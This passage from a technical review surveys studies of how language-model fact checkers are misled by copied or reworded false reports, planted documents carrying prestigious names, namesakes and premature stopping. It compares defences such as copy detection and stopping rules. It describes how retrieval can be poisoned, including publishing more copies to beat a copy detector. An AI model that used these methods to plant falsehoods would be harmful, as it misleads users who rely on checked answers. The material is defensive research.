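The two small models treated copies of a report as confirmation. For the Gemini models, the increase in acceptance from one report to three copies could be due to chance. Flash already accepted almost any claim after one report, while Pro responded to wording and accepted every claim that came in three differently worded versions. A language model can write three versions of one report in seconds, so different wording is poor evidence that reports are independent.

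Memory gave the models some protection against false claims that contradicted facts models commonly know. Without any report of these claims, phi4 accepted 7% of them and Pro accepted 6%. With three copies of a report, they accepted 24% and 16%. But the models resisted true updates to those facts about as strongly, so a checker that relies on memory to reject copied errors will also reject accurate new information.

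Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, compared the effects of repetition and source reputation by giving 13 open-weight models two conflicting records about a fictional person or thing. The models generally preferred government sources to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals and social media users. But when a social media user's record appeared twice, every model preferred it to the government's, even though both copies came from the same user. When a single copy was attributed to two users, the models still preferred the government's record, so they were responding mainly to repeated text. In the test by Metales and colleagues, by contrast, Llama 3.2 accepted none of the false claims when all three copies came from one outlet.

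According to *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), models adopt an outside error more often when it matches an answer they already treat as plausible. This adds a risk to self-checks. A model that wrote 1894 because it confused the two bridges is especially likely to accept the same error from a blog. Experiments that plant arbitrary false answers may understate this risk.

### What checking instructions recovered

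*DRNoise* added three different instructions to GPT-5.4's prompt. The false document had made the model lose 69 correct answers, and the last column shows the share of them that each instruction recovered.

| Instruction | Correct out of 100 | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | – |
| Verify the answer against the retrieved documents and keep searching | 28 | 23% |
| Check any directly stated answer against the underlying records | 67 | 80% |
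| Find and cite at least two independent records before answering | 64 | 75% |

The two stronger instructions also warned the model about summaries that state an answer directly, and the false document was such a summary. Their results show what a model can do when it knows what sort of page to distrust. A checker on the open web usually won't know that, so the general instruction is the fairer test. It recovered less than a quarter of the loss.

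Zhu and colleagues also tried a general instruction asking for primary or independent sources for every claim that mattered to the conclusion. In DeerFlow, it reduced adoption of the false conclusions from 60–76%, depending on the model, to 37–57%. A second agent that checked the finished report claim by claim reduced it to 20–58%. With both defences, adoption was 15–62%, and for one model, Intern-S1-Pro, it was higher than with either defence alone. The second agent searched the same collection as the first, so it could find the false documents again and treat them as support.

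### What comparing sources recovered

Metales and colleagues tried to counter copying by grouping near-identical reports and showing the checker only the earliest one from each group. They tested this on a simulated news stream in which each false claim had one original report and ten copies.

| Checker | False claims accepted, all reports | False claims accepted, one per group | True claims accepted, all reports | True claims accepted, one per group |
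|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 56% | 35% | 28% | 24% |
| phi4 14B | 57% | 33% | 51% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75% | 65% | 85% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63% | 47% | 69% | 67% |

Removing copies caused only a small loss of true claims. It helped Flash least, because Flash accepts the first report it reads.

Telling the checker about the copying worked less well. When told in a note that all three reports were reprints of one story, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the false claims, down from 76%, but it also rejected every true claim about the invented people. The note made it stricter but no better at telling true claims from false ones. The two small models showed no significant change.

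Grouping by similar text failed completely when a language model had reworded the copies. Metales and colleagues therefore treated a later report as a copy if less than 40% of its names, dates, numbers and quotations were missing from the earlier one. This rule caught 91% of phi4's rewrites and wrongly flagged 1 of 100 independent reports. In a test with real articles, it helped cut phi4's acceptance of reworded false claims from at least 57%, when the model received every report, to 14%. But the method recognised only 17% of articles that journalists had written from a shared source, because journalists usually add their own details.

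Counting sources is a poor substitute for judging them. A rule that accepted any claim backed by two apparently independent groups of sources let through 57% of the copied false claims and only half of the true ones. The copy detector recognised 92% of lightly edited copies, so with ten copies the chance that at least one passes as a new source is 1 − 0.92^10, or 57%. Someone can defeat the rule by publishing more copies.

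### What credibility weighting recovered

Another approach gives more weight to sources that seem reliable. The evidence for it is thinner and comes mostly from easy settings. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) found that ranking by source type reduced the retrieval of false documents in a collection of 120 health documents, but the unreliable documents were labeled as such. In *ReliableRAG*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a language model score the credibility of individual facts instead of whole documents, and reported better answers than existing methods on three question sets with planted falsehoods. The scoring model may still rate a false statement as credible if it has learned the same error.

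Schuster and colleagues told models to assess each source's credibility and ignore simple repetition. This weakened the effect of repetition but usually didn't restore the models' original preferences. Extra training worked better. For the small model Gemma 3 4B, training combined with a credibility prompt cut the effect of repeating a social media record from 33.2 points to 7.2.

Corrective RAG, a method designed to correct bad retrieval, did badly on RAGuard. It scores the relevance of each document and searches the web when the scores are low, which happened in 70% of cases. Llama 2 judged 50.6% of the claims correctly without documents and 37.2% with this method. Zeng and colleagues attribute the failure partly to the extra web pages, which were often too general to settle a political claim. Relevance scores also don't detect misleading posts, which can be entirely relevant.

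Weighting by credibility also works only if a page's appearance is a fair guide to its reliability. In *DRNoise*, presenting the false answer as a hedged, anonymous forum post raised GPT-5.4's score from 12 to 35, so the model discounted a weak source. Presenting it as an official audit report left the score at 12. In the deep-research tests, false documents carrying the names of prestigious institutions misled the open-source systems in 61.0% of reports, compared with 46.2% for low-authority sources. For Gemini Deep Research, the figures were 54% and 8%. A system that trusts institutional names will be easier to mislead with a false page that carries a respected name, even though it will resist most anonymous posts.

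## Pages about a different person, place or event

Rating sources by credibility does little to prevent conflation, because every page can be accurate. An article that dates the opening of London Bridge to 1831 is right about the previous bridge but doesn't answer a question about the present one. The checker has to establish which subject a page describes, as well as whether the page is true.

### A false biography made of true claims

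Wikipedia has articles on two men named Dick Hanley, a swimmer born in 1936 and an American football figure who died on 16 December 1970. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, had Llama-2-13b-chat use Wikipedia passages to write a biography of Dick Hanley. The biography described one man who was born in 1936 and died in 1970.

A checker that splits the biography into claims and looks for support for each would get these results:

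| Claim | Swimmer's article | Footballer's article | Either article |
|---|---|---|---|
| He was a swimmer | Supported | Not supported | Supported |
| He was born in 1936 | Supported | Not supported | Supported |
| He died on 16 December 1970 | Not supported | Supported | Supported |
| Total | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

All three claims pass, although no single man fits all of them. The error is in the word "he", which attributes the claims to one person, and it is lost when the text is split into separate claims. SAFE rewrites each claim to stand on its own, but this doesn't solve the problem, because "Dick Hanley died in 1970" could refer to either man.

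FActScore, a common measure of factual accuracy, is the share of claims that a source such as Wikipedia supports, so this biography scores 100%. Chiang and Lee's version, D-FActScore, groups the claims that a reader would take to be about one person, finds the article that best matches each group, and checks the group against that article alone. The three claims in the table would score 67% on D-FActScore.

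Chiang and Lee collected 500 ambiguous names, each shared by an average of 4.6 Wikipedia subjects, and gave models the top five passages for each name. Human raters scored 100 biographies from each of three models. The last two columns show how far the entity-aware score fell below FActScore, first with human raters and then with an automatic version that used GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT.

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | Gap, human raters | Gap, automatic |
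|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 98.3% | 92.1% | 6.2 points | 2.4 points |
| Tulu-v2-13b | 91.9% | 83.2% | 8.7 points | 7.3 points |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 94.8% | 78.4% | 16.4 points | 8.9 points |

FActScore ranks Llama above Tulu, while the entity-aware score reverses the order. Llama was good at copying sentences from the passages but bad at distinguishing between the people they described. ChatGPT usually wrote a separate biography for each person.

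The automatic version found only about half of Llama's gap, so a model told to separate people can still miss many cases where they are mixed. Its source, Wikipedia, also made the task easier, because titles such as "Dick Hanley (Swimmer)" identify the subject more clearly than most web pages do. These models are now old, but the flaw in claim-by-claim scoring doesn't depend on the model.

### Answers that merge two subjects

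In *AmbigDocs*, Lee, Ye and Choi (2024) studied the same problem with 36,098 questions about people, places and things that share a name. They gave each model documents about the different subjects and sorted its answers into five categories. The table shows GPT-4's results on 500 questions, with and without two worked examples in the prompt.

| Category | What the answer contains | No examples | Two examples |
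|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Every valid answer, each matched to its subject | 38.9% | 58.6% |
| Partial | Some of the valid answers, each matched to its subject | 25.0% | 24.0% |
| Ambiguous | One valid answer, without specifying the subject | 12.0% | 3.4% |
| Merged | Several answers, without separating the subjects | 21.0% | 12.8% |
| No answer | No valid answer | 3.1% | 1.2% |

The four other models, all smaller or older, merged subjects in 19% to 23% of their answers without examples, about as often as GPT-4. The true rates may be somewhat lower, because the automatic sorting also counts an answer as merged if it identifies one subject but not another.

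Llama 2 7B was asked when Senator Grundy served in the United States Senate. Felix Grundy served from 1829 to 1838, and Joseph R. Grundy from 1929 to 1930. The model answered that Senator Grundy served from 1929 to 1930 "and again" from 1829 to 1838. Impossible dates like these are one of the few signs of conflation that a checker can spot in the answer itself.

The models did much better with one document at a time. On a measure of how many answers a model found and matched to their subjects, GPT-4 scored 0.82 with a single document and 0.47 with the full set, although the single-document grading was more lenient about names.

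When an answer could refer to either of two people, a checker's verdict may depend on which page the search returns first. For example, "1829 to 1838" is right for one Senator Grundy and wrong for the other. The checker should leave such a case undecided unless the question or its context identifies the senator.

### When some of the pages are also false

Pages can disagree because they describe different subjects or because one of them is false, and the two cases need opposite treatment. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) introduces RAMDocs, a set of 500 questions that includes both kinds of conflict. In one example, documents give three birth years for Michael Jordan. The basketball player was born in 1963 and the professor in 1956, so a good answer includes both years. It leaves out the third, 1998, which comes from a document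 about the basketball player that the researchers altered.

Each question has 5.53 documents on average, of which 3.84 support a valid answer and the rest are false or irrelevant. A response counts as correct only if it includes every valid answer and none of the planted false ones.

| Model | No documents | All documents in one prompt | One agent per document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.8% | 32.6% | 34.4% |
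| GPT-4o-mini | 2.5% | 25.0% | 28.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 4.2% | 20.6% | 26.4% |

In the last column, a separate copy of the model reads each document and proposes an answer. Another copy combines the proposals, and the first copies can revise their answers over up to three rounds.

The scores are low partly because the grading is strict. A model that gives the basketball player's birth year but omits the professor's fails the question, even if everything it said is true.

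When search results cover two subjects with the same name, a model tends to overlook the one with fewer pages. In a separate test with two valid answers and no false or irrelevant documents, Wang and colleagues raised the number of documents supporting one answer from one to three. Accuracy fell by up to 8% when Llama read all the documents in one prompt. A checker could therefore reject a correct answer about a little-known person because most of the pages describe a famous namesake.

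Results from November 2026 are no better. In *A Single Pass Captures the Gain of Document Assessment in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026) tested five open-weight models, including two Qwen3 models and Llama 3.1 70B, and found accuracies of 14% to 23% on RAMDocs. These scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because the prompt was different and each model received at most five documents. The five models are also much weaker than the best models of late 2026.

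When the model scored each document's relevance before answering, accuracy changed by −0.4 to +2.4 points. More than half of the questions had five documents or fewer, so for those questions scoring could only reorder the documents. Relevance is also the wrong test for conflation, because a page about another Michael Jordan can look entirely relevant to a question about when Michael Jordan was born.

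### Can newer models tell namesakes apart?

Recent models are much better at judging whether two names refer to the same person when they have identifying details to compare. In *When Names Cross Scripts*, Chen and Zhang (2026) asked five models whether two mentions of a name in records of the Mongol world referred to the same person. The models could answer "same", "different" or "ambiguous". With names alone, three GPT-5.6 models and Gemini 3.7 Flash were right on 5% to 32% of 108 pairs and abstained on most of the others. When each name came with details from its own source, such as dates and family ties, they were right on 99% to 100%.

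Five of the pairs were different people with identical names. On these pairs, the five models got 0 of 25 decisions right from names alone and 24 of 25 right with the sourced details. The zero includes abstentions, which counted as failures. Three of the models never made a wrong decision from names alone anywhere in the test, so they must have abstained on all five pairs.

The small model Qwen3-8B never abstained when given only names. It also correctly separated ten pairs when given only the details, but merged them when given the names as well.

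The test was easier than a web search, where a checker has to find reliable details itself, because Chen and Zhang had already matched each mention with such details. The results suggest that strong models can tell namesakes apart if someone collects the details first.

### Near matches in the news

A page can be about the right person or event and still give a fact for the wrong date, edition, group or unit. This affects a check the same way a page about a namesake does, and the available evidence suggests it happens more often.

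*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots with web search, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,100 multiple-choice questions. The questions came from BBC News articles published in six languages over two weeks in February 2026. The study did not measure how well the chatbots checked answers.

The chatbots were right 88.1% of the time. Three language models classified the 1,497 errors by cause. They classified 38.8% as failures to find relevant content and 32.7% as "source divergence", in which the chatbot found a relevant page whose details differed from those the question asked about. Only 4.5% came from attributing a fact to the wrong person, organisation or place.

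The table gives examples of near matches from the study.

| What differs | The question needs | The chatbot used |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Total imports | Crude oil imports |
| Group | All cricket participants | Men only |
| Event | The date of a decree | The date of the vote before it |
| Unit and rounding | The article's "2,500 miles" | The standard figure of 4,096 km |

The shares are approximate, since all three models assigned the same cause to only 54.5% of the errors. Some of the details counted as wrong may be true. An article in Hindi put Indian sailors at 7% of the world's merchant mariners, while English-language sources gave 10% to 12%. A checker that relied on the English sources would reject an answer that reported the article correctly. It should first check whether the figures cover the same year and group.

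Suzgun and colleagues also put such mix-ups into the questions themselves. One question asked who the six survivors of an avalanche near Lake Tahoe were, but the article had described the nine people who died. The tempting option, six friends and three guides, matched the number of dead. On such questions, the accuracy of four chatbots fell from 88–96% to 19–70%.

Claude 4.5 Sonnet detected 78% of the false premises but responded correctly to only 46% of the questions. A checker has an easier task, because detecting the mismatch is enough to keep it from passing the answer, even if it can't find the correct one.

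### Keeping subjects apart

The studies support a procedure with three steps, although the evidence for each comes from a different kind of task.

Before searching, the checker should decide which details identify the subject. For a person, these could be a full name, an occupation, dates and a place. For a number, they are the period, the group it covers and the unit. The checker should take these details from the question and its context, because the candidate answer may already confuse one subject with another. When the candidate is a whole biography, the checker has to group its claims by person first, as Chiang and Lee did.

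*mimeo* (2026), a system that collects a person's published work, applies this step by running one search to check whether a name is ambiguous. If it is, the system waits for the user to choose a person. This shows that the step is practical, but not how much it improves accuracy. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (Suresh Babu and Indukuri, 2026) measured the effect on agents that send emails and update records. In 60 tasks designed to be confusing, agents without this step acted on the wrong person or item in 24% to 26% of runs. Agents that had to identify the target first never made this mistake, but they completed fewer tasks because they did not act when the target was unclear.

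The checker should copy the details from each page before it looks at the answer the page gives, and any later summary must keep them. Chen and Zhang's results are the best support for this step. Reading documents separately also helped in Wang and colleagues' experiments, where one agent per document scored 4.0 to 11.5 points higher than a single prompt on 1,000 AmbigDocs questions, though the extra model calls and rounds of discussion may explain part of the gain. Given how Qwen3-8B behaved, it may be worth removing the names before a small checker compares the details.

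A checker should combine two pages only if their details don't conflict and they share at least one detail besides the name. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (2026) used a prompt that tells a model to compare two records by looking for contradictions in dates, identity numbers and other details. A 14-billion-parameter model reached an F1 score of 98.23%, a measure that penalises both false matches and missed ones. Under that prompt, two records count as a match if nothing conflicts. This is reasonable for records with many fields, but a web page that gives only a name will rarely conflict with anything.

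For the question about the present London Bridge, the record could look like this:

| Page | Name on the page | Other identifying details | Opening year | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History of the bridge | London Bridge | The bridge now in use in London | 1973 | Use |
| Article about a bridge in Arizona | London Bridge | Moved there from London | 1831 | Set aside, different bridge |
| Travel blog | London Bridge | None in the text | 1894 | Set aside, only the name matches |

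When the checker tests whether a page is about the right bridge, it must ignore the opening year, because that is the fact in dispute. If it treated every different year as a sign of a different bridge, it could never catch a wrong year on a page about the right one. In the RAMDocs example, the page that gives 1998 is about the basketball player but has the wrong birth year. The checker can recognise this because every other detail matches him.

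## Deciding when the evidence is enough

After sorting its three pages, the checker in the London Bridge example has one usable page, a history of the bridge that gives 1973. It could reject 1894 now or look for a second source first. If it stops, the verdict rests on a single page, but further searches may bring in misleading pages.

### Four stopping rules

Search systems use four main rules to end a search, and often combine them.

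| Rule | The search ends when | It stops too early if | It runs too long if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of rounds | The count runs out | The question needs another round | The first round settled the question |
| The model's own judgement | The model considers the evidence sufficient | A partial or false page looks like an answer | The model doesn't act on what it has noticed |
| Separate audit | A second model or prompt approves the stop | The auditor overlooks a gap | The auditor asks for evidence that doesn't exist |
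| Every condition supported | Each part of the question has a supporting passage | The list omits a condition, or a false page supports one | No page documents one of the conditions |

A fixed number of rounds makes costs predictable but doesn't depend on what the search has found. SAGE, for example, did worse with four rounds than with three. A limit is still useful as a backstop because each of the other rules can fail to end a search.

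A model's own judgement is more flexible but needs outside correction. *SeekerGym* (2026), a benchmark that measures how completely agents gather information on a topic, found that models' estimates of their own completeness were imperfect. The estimates became usable for deciding when to stop searching once the researchers calibrated them with a statistical method.

The rule that every condition be supported is the most explicit of the four. Roh and Han (2026), in *HALT*, apply it as follows:

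1. A small model reads the question and lists the claims that the evidence has to support, one for each step of reasoning.
2. After each search, a trained verifier compares the new sentences with each claim and labels them a match, a partial match or no match.
3. The search ends when every claim has a match, or after eight rounds.

For the London Bridge question, the list would need one claim that identifies the present bridge and another that dates its opening.

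The rule cut a 3-billion-parameter agent's searches by 20% to 45% when the claims came from the question sets' own annotations, and accuracy changed by −0.9 to +1.5 points. The savings were smaller when a model had to write the claims from the question alone, as it would in practice. The rule also ended searches much less often when the agent searched all of Wikipedia instead of a few supplied passages. On one set of questions, it ended only 2.4% of searches.

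HALT controls agents that answer questions, so a checker would need to adapt it. HALT keeps the best match it has found for each claim, so once it has matched a false claim, a later page can't undo the match. A checker should reopen a claim when it finds a contradiction. It can also reject an answer sooner than it can accept one, because a correct answer has to meet every condition and a single reliable contradiction shows that at least one is not met.

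### Answering before the evidence is there

In *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?*, Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025) measured how often search agents answer too soon. Their benchmark, SeekBench, covers 28,493 runs on seven sets of questions. They compared an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model with four search agents trained from it by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes.

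GPT-4.1-mini judged the evidence after each search. It saw the query and the documents that the query had returned, and decided two things:

- whether the evidence was sufficient, meaning that the answer seemed to be present;
- whether it was clear, meaning that the documents addressed one subject and not, say, two films with the same title.

Evidence counted as good only if it met both criteria. On runs that experts had labelled, GPT-4.1-mini agreed with the experts at a kappa of 0.73, compared with 0.81 among the experts.

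This method evaluates each result against the latest query, not the original question. As a result, a run that found a clear answer to its first sub-question counted as having good evidence even if it never looked into the second, while a run that pieced its answer together from several incomplete results did not.

Shao and colleagues report two very different figures for the trained agents. In the appendix, these agents answered before reaching good evidence in 76.5% of runs. In the main results, 35.3% of their runs ended in an answer without ever reaching good evidence, compared with 63.1% for the untrained model.

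The two figures probably have different denominators. If the 76.5% refers only to runs that never reached good evidence, then about 46% of all runs never reached it (0.353 / 0.765), and the agents answered in roughly three quarters of those runs instead of declining. This reading is a guess, but it fits both figures. The 35.3% is safer to quote because its definition is clearer.

By either figure, the agents often answered without good evidence. Those answers were right 8.4% of the time, compared with 31.6% for answers given with good evidence. Search-R1, the most cautious of the four agents, answered without good evidence in only 22.6% of runs, but in 18.7% it had good evidence and gave no answer.

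Roh and Han found the same fault in a 7-billion-parameter agent that decided for itself when to stop. On 51% of HotpotQA questions and 79% of MuSiQue questions, it stopped while at least one necessary claim still lacked support, according to their verifier. When they made the agent continue on those HotpotQA questions until every claim had support or it reached the limit, its accuracy on them rose from 16.2% to 32.3%.

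Much stronger models also stop early, at least in other work. *DOGBENCH* (Liu, Silva and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on updating software documentation. In 33.1% of 1,267 submissions, the agents missed decisive evidence and filled the gap with plausible assumptions.

### Judging a result useless and searching on

An agent can also recognise that a search is failing and carry on anyway. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that separates what agents notice from what they do. Each HotpotQA question came with ten paragraphs, two of which contained the facts needed to answer it. The agent could search, look something up within a page or give a final answer, with a limit of eight actions in total.

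The researchers made a search fail by replacing its result with a paragraph from an unrelated question. In one condition every search failed, in another none did, and in the other four the searches failed for only part of the run. An agent would therefore do badly if it always gave up early or never gave up.

After each result, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the agent in the copy whether the result was useful or useless. They left this exchange out of the original conversation, so the question couldn't influence the agent's next action.

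Every model whose judgements were recorded recognised 97% to 100% of the failed results as useless, but most of the models rarely acted on this. After five useless results in a row, Qwen3-8B answered on 1 of 292 questions and Qwen3-32B on 19 of 284. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered on only 1 of the 284 questions where this happened, although it got 114 of them right when the software made it answer at that point.

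Llama-3.1-8B answered at once at only 32 of the 595 decision points where its own estimates favoured doing so. Expected gains from further searches therefore don't explain why it continued at the rest, although they might explain why some other agents did.

Zhang and colleagues then tried several ways to get the agents to stop. The table shows the share of questions answered correctly, averaged over the six conditions.

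| Instruction or rule | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.2% | 26.3% | 44.8% | 50.9% |
| Permission to answer from memory | 21.3% | 26.9% | 42.3% | 51.7% |
| Permission, plus a stated budget and countdown | 32.8% | 31.2% | 46.4% | 58.1% |
| Permission, plus an instruction to stop after five useless results | 20.6% | 26.7% | 43.9% | 52.6% |
| Forced answer after five useless results | 23.7% | 32.8% | 47.4% | 57.2% |
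| Stated budget and forced answer | 37.5% | 33.7% | 47.8% | 57.8% |

Permission to stop barely changed how two of the smaller models behaved, but it made Qwen3-8B stop too readily. In tests where search recovered after three failures, Qwen3-8B answered 55% of questions before seeing any real results.

Telling the agents their budget improved accuracy, but mainly because it made them answer before they ran out of actions. When a search was failing, the three smaller models gave 51% to 79% of their answers on the last permitted action. When the researchers doubled the budget from eight actions to sixteen, these models waited until the sixteenth to answer, made roughly twice as many calls and did no better.

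Writing the five-result rule into the prompt had little effect, and showing the three smaller models a running count didn't make them follow it either. The rule worked reliably only when the software enforced it by removing every option except giving a final answer. Enforcing it this way raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy from 50.1% to 59.8%, and the stopping point stayed the same when the budget doubled.

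To test whether the agents' decisions to stop depended on the evidence, the researchers compared decisions made at the same step. The score was the probability of answering when every result so far had been useless, minus the probability when the latest was useless but an earlier one had been useful. An agent that gives up because its search keeps failing should score above zero. Without help, the four open models scored between −0.11 and −0.02. With the enforced rule, they scored between +0.33 and +0.37, but the rule itself largely produces those scores, so the rise in accuracy is better evidence that it helps.

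Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model whose decisions to stop partly followed the evidence without prompting, but it still used up its budget on 45% of the questions where the enforced rule would have stopped it. Qwen3-32B stopped much earlier in a reasoning mode, but it did so regardless of what the search had returned.

In the test most similar to answer checking, agents had to label 292 claims from FEVER, a fact-verification dataset, as supported or refuted. The enforced rule raised the three smaller models' accuracy by 12.9 to 20.1 percentage points. But unfinished runs counted as wrong, agents could not leave a claim undecided, and guessing would have been right half the time. Much of the gain may therefore come from agents finishing with an answer, whatever it was. A checker that can return "undecided" has less accuracy to gain from the rule, though the rule would still save searches.

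Stopping after five failed searches worked well when search recovered after at most three failures. When recovery took five failures, the rule stopped the search just before it would have recovered, and Qwen3-8B's accuracy was about 21 points lower than without the rule. A checking loop should count useless results in software and base its limit on its own search engine's failures. When it reaches the limit, it can try another search engine before stopping.

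### Training with paired cases

A model can also be trained to base its decision to stop on what it has found. But a model trained on successful runs may learn the wrong cue. If those runs tend to be long, for example, it may learn to stop after a certain length. *CaRT* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with pairs of nearly identical cases that call for opposite decisions.

They applied the method to medical diagnosis, where a model questions a simulated patient, and to mathematics. For diagnosis, they built the training pairs as follows:

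1. They looked for a point in a conversation where one question and its answer raised the success rate of a separate diagnostic model by at least 50%. They labelled the conversation up to and including that exchange "stop".
2. They replaced only that last exchange with another one, chosen so that the success rate fell below 30%. They labelled this version "continue".
3. GPT-4o wrote an explanation for each label, and the model trained on the conversations, explanations and labels together.

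Because the two conversations are almost the same length and differ only in the last exchange, the model has to learn what that exchange contributed. In mathematics, changing one step was rarely enough, so the researchers removed a longer section of the reasoning.

In both fields, the method improved success rates and made information gathering more efficient than other fine-tuning methods did. For a checker, a pair could be two identical searches about London Bridge, one ending with a page that dates the present bridge and the other with a page about its traffic.

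However, CaRT treats information as sufficient when a model is likely to give the right answer, but it can guess correctly from incomplete evidence. The labels on a checker's training pairs should therefore depend on whether the pages settle the question.

### Treating a stop as a proposal

In *Harness-Search* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2026), the component that proposes searches does not make the final decision to stop. It has to submit a request to a separate component, the auditor. Another component controls what goes into memory.

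The auditor tries to write an answer from the saved evidence alone. It checks whether the evidence is complete, supports the answer and fits together. If all three conditions hold, the search ends. If not, the auditor identifies the missing fact or connection, and the searching component has to change what it searches for.

The table compares Harness-Search with the best earlier system of its kind on each question set. All the systems use the same model, GPT-OSS-20B. Each figure is the share of relevant documents in the final evidence.

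| Question set | Best earlier system | Harness-Search | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | 29.9% | 57.8% | 27.9 |
| Synthetic web questions | 52.0% | 62.2% | 10.2 |
| US company filings | 21.9% | 38.0% | 16.1 |
| LongSealQA | 84.4% | 89.0% | 4.6 |

These gains are in finding and keeping evidence, not in checking answers, and they come from the whole system. An auditor that sends the system back to search should mainly increase the number of relevant documents found. On the synthetic web questions, Harness-Search found 70.0% of the relevant documents while searching, slightly fewer than the earlier system's 70.9%, but it kept more of them, so the auditor probably contributed little. On BrowseComp-Plus, Harness-Search found 66.9%, against 43.3% for the same earlier system, so the audit may have helped there.

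The auditor can check an answer only against the evidence that the memory component has saved. If a page that contradicts the answer isn't saved, the auditor may approve the answer even if it is wrong, because the saved evidence supports it. A checking loop should therefore give the auditor contradicting passages as well as supporting ones.

An auditor can also do harm by interrupting a run that was going well. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* reports this for agents doing other tasks. On tasks where agents usually succeeded, a critic's interventions either made no difference or lowered the success rate by up to 26 points. On one benchmark where agents usually failed, interventions raised it by 2.8 points. The break-even rule for searching also applies to interventions, and the paper recommends a trial on 50 tasks to find out whether they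 help or harm a given system.

### Searching with the answer in hand

The opposite fault, over-searching, is easy to overlook because a long search looks careful. Xie and colleagues let o4-mini make from 0 to 19 searches. Its accuracy on ordinary questions rose sharply with the first search, peaked at around seven and then levelled off. As the number of searches increased, the model became steadily worse at declining questions that had no answer, and the cost per correct response kept rising.

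When Xie and colleagues replaced an up-to-date copy of Wikipedia with a noisy collection of web pages, the cost per correct response rose to about 3.6 times its previous level because the models kept searching for better results.

*KARL* (2026), a report from the software company Databricks on training search agents, shows how much an agent can keep searching after it has found everything it needs. The researchers picked 87 BrowseComp-Plus questions on which three versions of an agent had all found every necessary document. When the original model, GLM 4.5 Air, answered wrongly, it had made an average of 134 more searches after finding the last of those documents. Two rounds of reinforcement learning reduced this to 56.5, and accuracy on the 87 questions rose from 53% to 71%.

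Individual runs show why it is hard to draw a line between thoroughness and waste:

- KARL had the right answer at step 7 of one run but made more than ten further searches, some to confirm that the answer met every condition.
- On a question with five conditions, GLM 4.5 Air tried to verify them all and used up its 200 steps without answering. KARL answered with the last condition unverified, after 57 steps in one attempt and 7 in another.
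- On a third question, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave up after 25 steps and concluded that the information was unavailable. KARL continued and found the answer at step 155.
- KARL gave up after 13 queries on a question about sports statistics. It had already retrieved the figures it needed but kept searching for a ready-made total instead of doing the arithmetic.

Training also increased the share of runs in which KARL gave up early. The researchers suspect it had learned to associate short searches with correct answers.

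An agent that has to produce an answer may reasonably assume the last condition holds without verifying it, but there is less justification for a checker to do so. In the London Bridge question, the condition most likely to go unverified is the word "present", which determines whether the answer is 1973 or 1831. Searching again for a condition that several independent pages already support adds little, so before each new search a checker should identify an open condition that the search could settle, and stop if there isn't one.

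### When the search finds nothing

A search can fail to support an answer in two ways. It may find evidence against the answer, such as an official history that gives 1973 instead of 1894. Or it may find no evidence either way. SAGE treated the second case as the first when it rejected the claim about Donnie Yen's wushu tournaments because its search results didn't mention them.

Finding nothing does count against an answer if a supporting page would probably have turned up had the answer been right. Let *d* be the chance of finding support for a right answer and *f* the chance of finding apparent support for a wrong one. After a search that finds no support:

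new odds that the answer is right = old odds × (1 − d) / (1 − f)

Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right before the search, and f is 0.1. For a famous bridge, d might be 0.9, and an empty search lowers the chance to about 21%. For a minor actor's early tournaments, d might be 0.2, and the chance falls only to 67%. If the search tool is broken, d and f are both zero and the chance stays at 70%.

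Direct evidence that a question can't be answered is rare. Xie and colleagues had a model classify the documents that searches returned for unanswerable questions, and only 13% to 22% of them indicated a problem with the question. When all the classified documents indicated a problem, six models correctly declined to answer 89% to 99% of the time, compared with 16% to 20% when all of them seemed to support an answer.

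Some of that difference may come from the questions, since a well-known false premise is easier to recognise and more likely to have pages that correct it. Adding ten correcting documents to the collection for each question raised the rate of correct refusals by only 3.6 points on average, perhaps because the searches seldom ranked them highly. Changes to the prompt, such as asking the model to assess first whether the question had an answer, raised that rate by 11.5 points on average but slightly lowered accuracy on ordinary questions.

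A checking loop therefore needs a way to end without a finding. *Stateful Evidence-Driven Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Iterative Reasoning* (2026) builds this into its stopping rule, which treats having enough evidence and being unable to answer reliably within the permitted rounds as separate outcomes. A checker could use the following scheme:

| What the search has found | Verdict | What to record |
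|---|---|---|
| Reliable support for every condition and no credible contradiction | Correct | The supporting passages |
| A reliable page about the right subject that contradicts the answer | Incorrect | The contradicting passage |
| Credible pages that disagree | Undecided | The passages on each side |
| Working searches, but nothing that settles the question | Undecided | The open condition and the queries tried |
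| A failed search tool or an exhausted budget | Undecided | The reason the search ended and what remains unchecked |

It is important to record why a case is undecided because different reasons need different follow-up. Another search engine may settle a case where the search tool failed, while a case with no relevant pages may need a person with access to other sources.

If the system must answer yes or no, it can use its closed-book verdict but should label it as coming from memory. When Zhang and colleagues forced agents to answer after five useless results, Claude Haiku 4.5 was right about 40% of the time and the smaller models only 15% to 17%.

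## Summarising the evidence before judging it

A checker can justify its verdict only if it still has the deciding passage when the search ends. That passage is often missing because a model has replaced the pages with shorter notes during the search.

### Where compression happens

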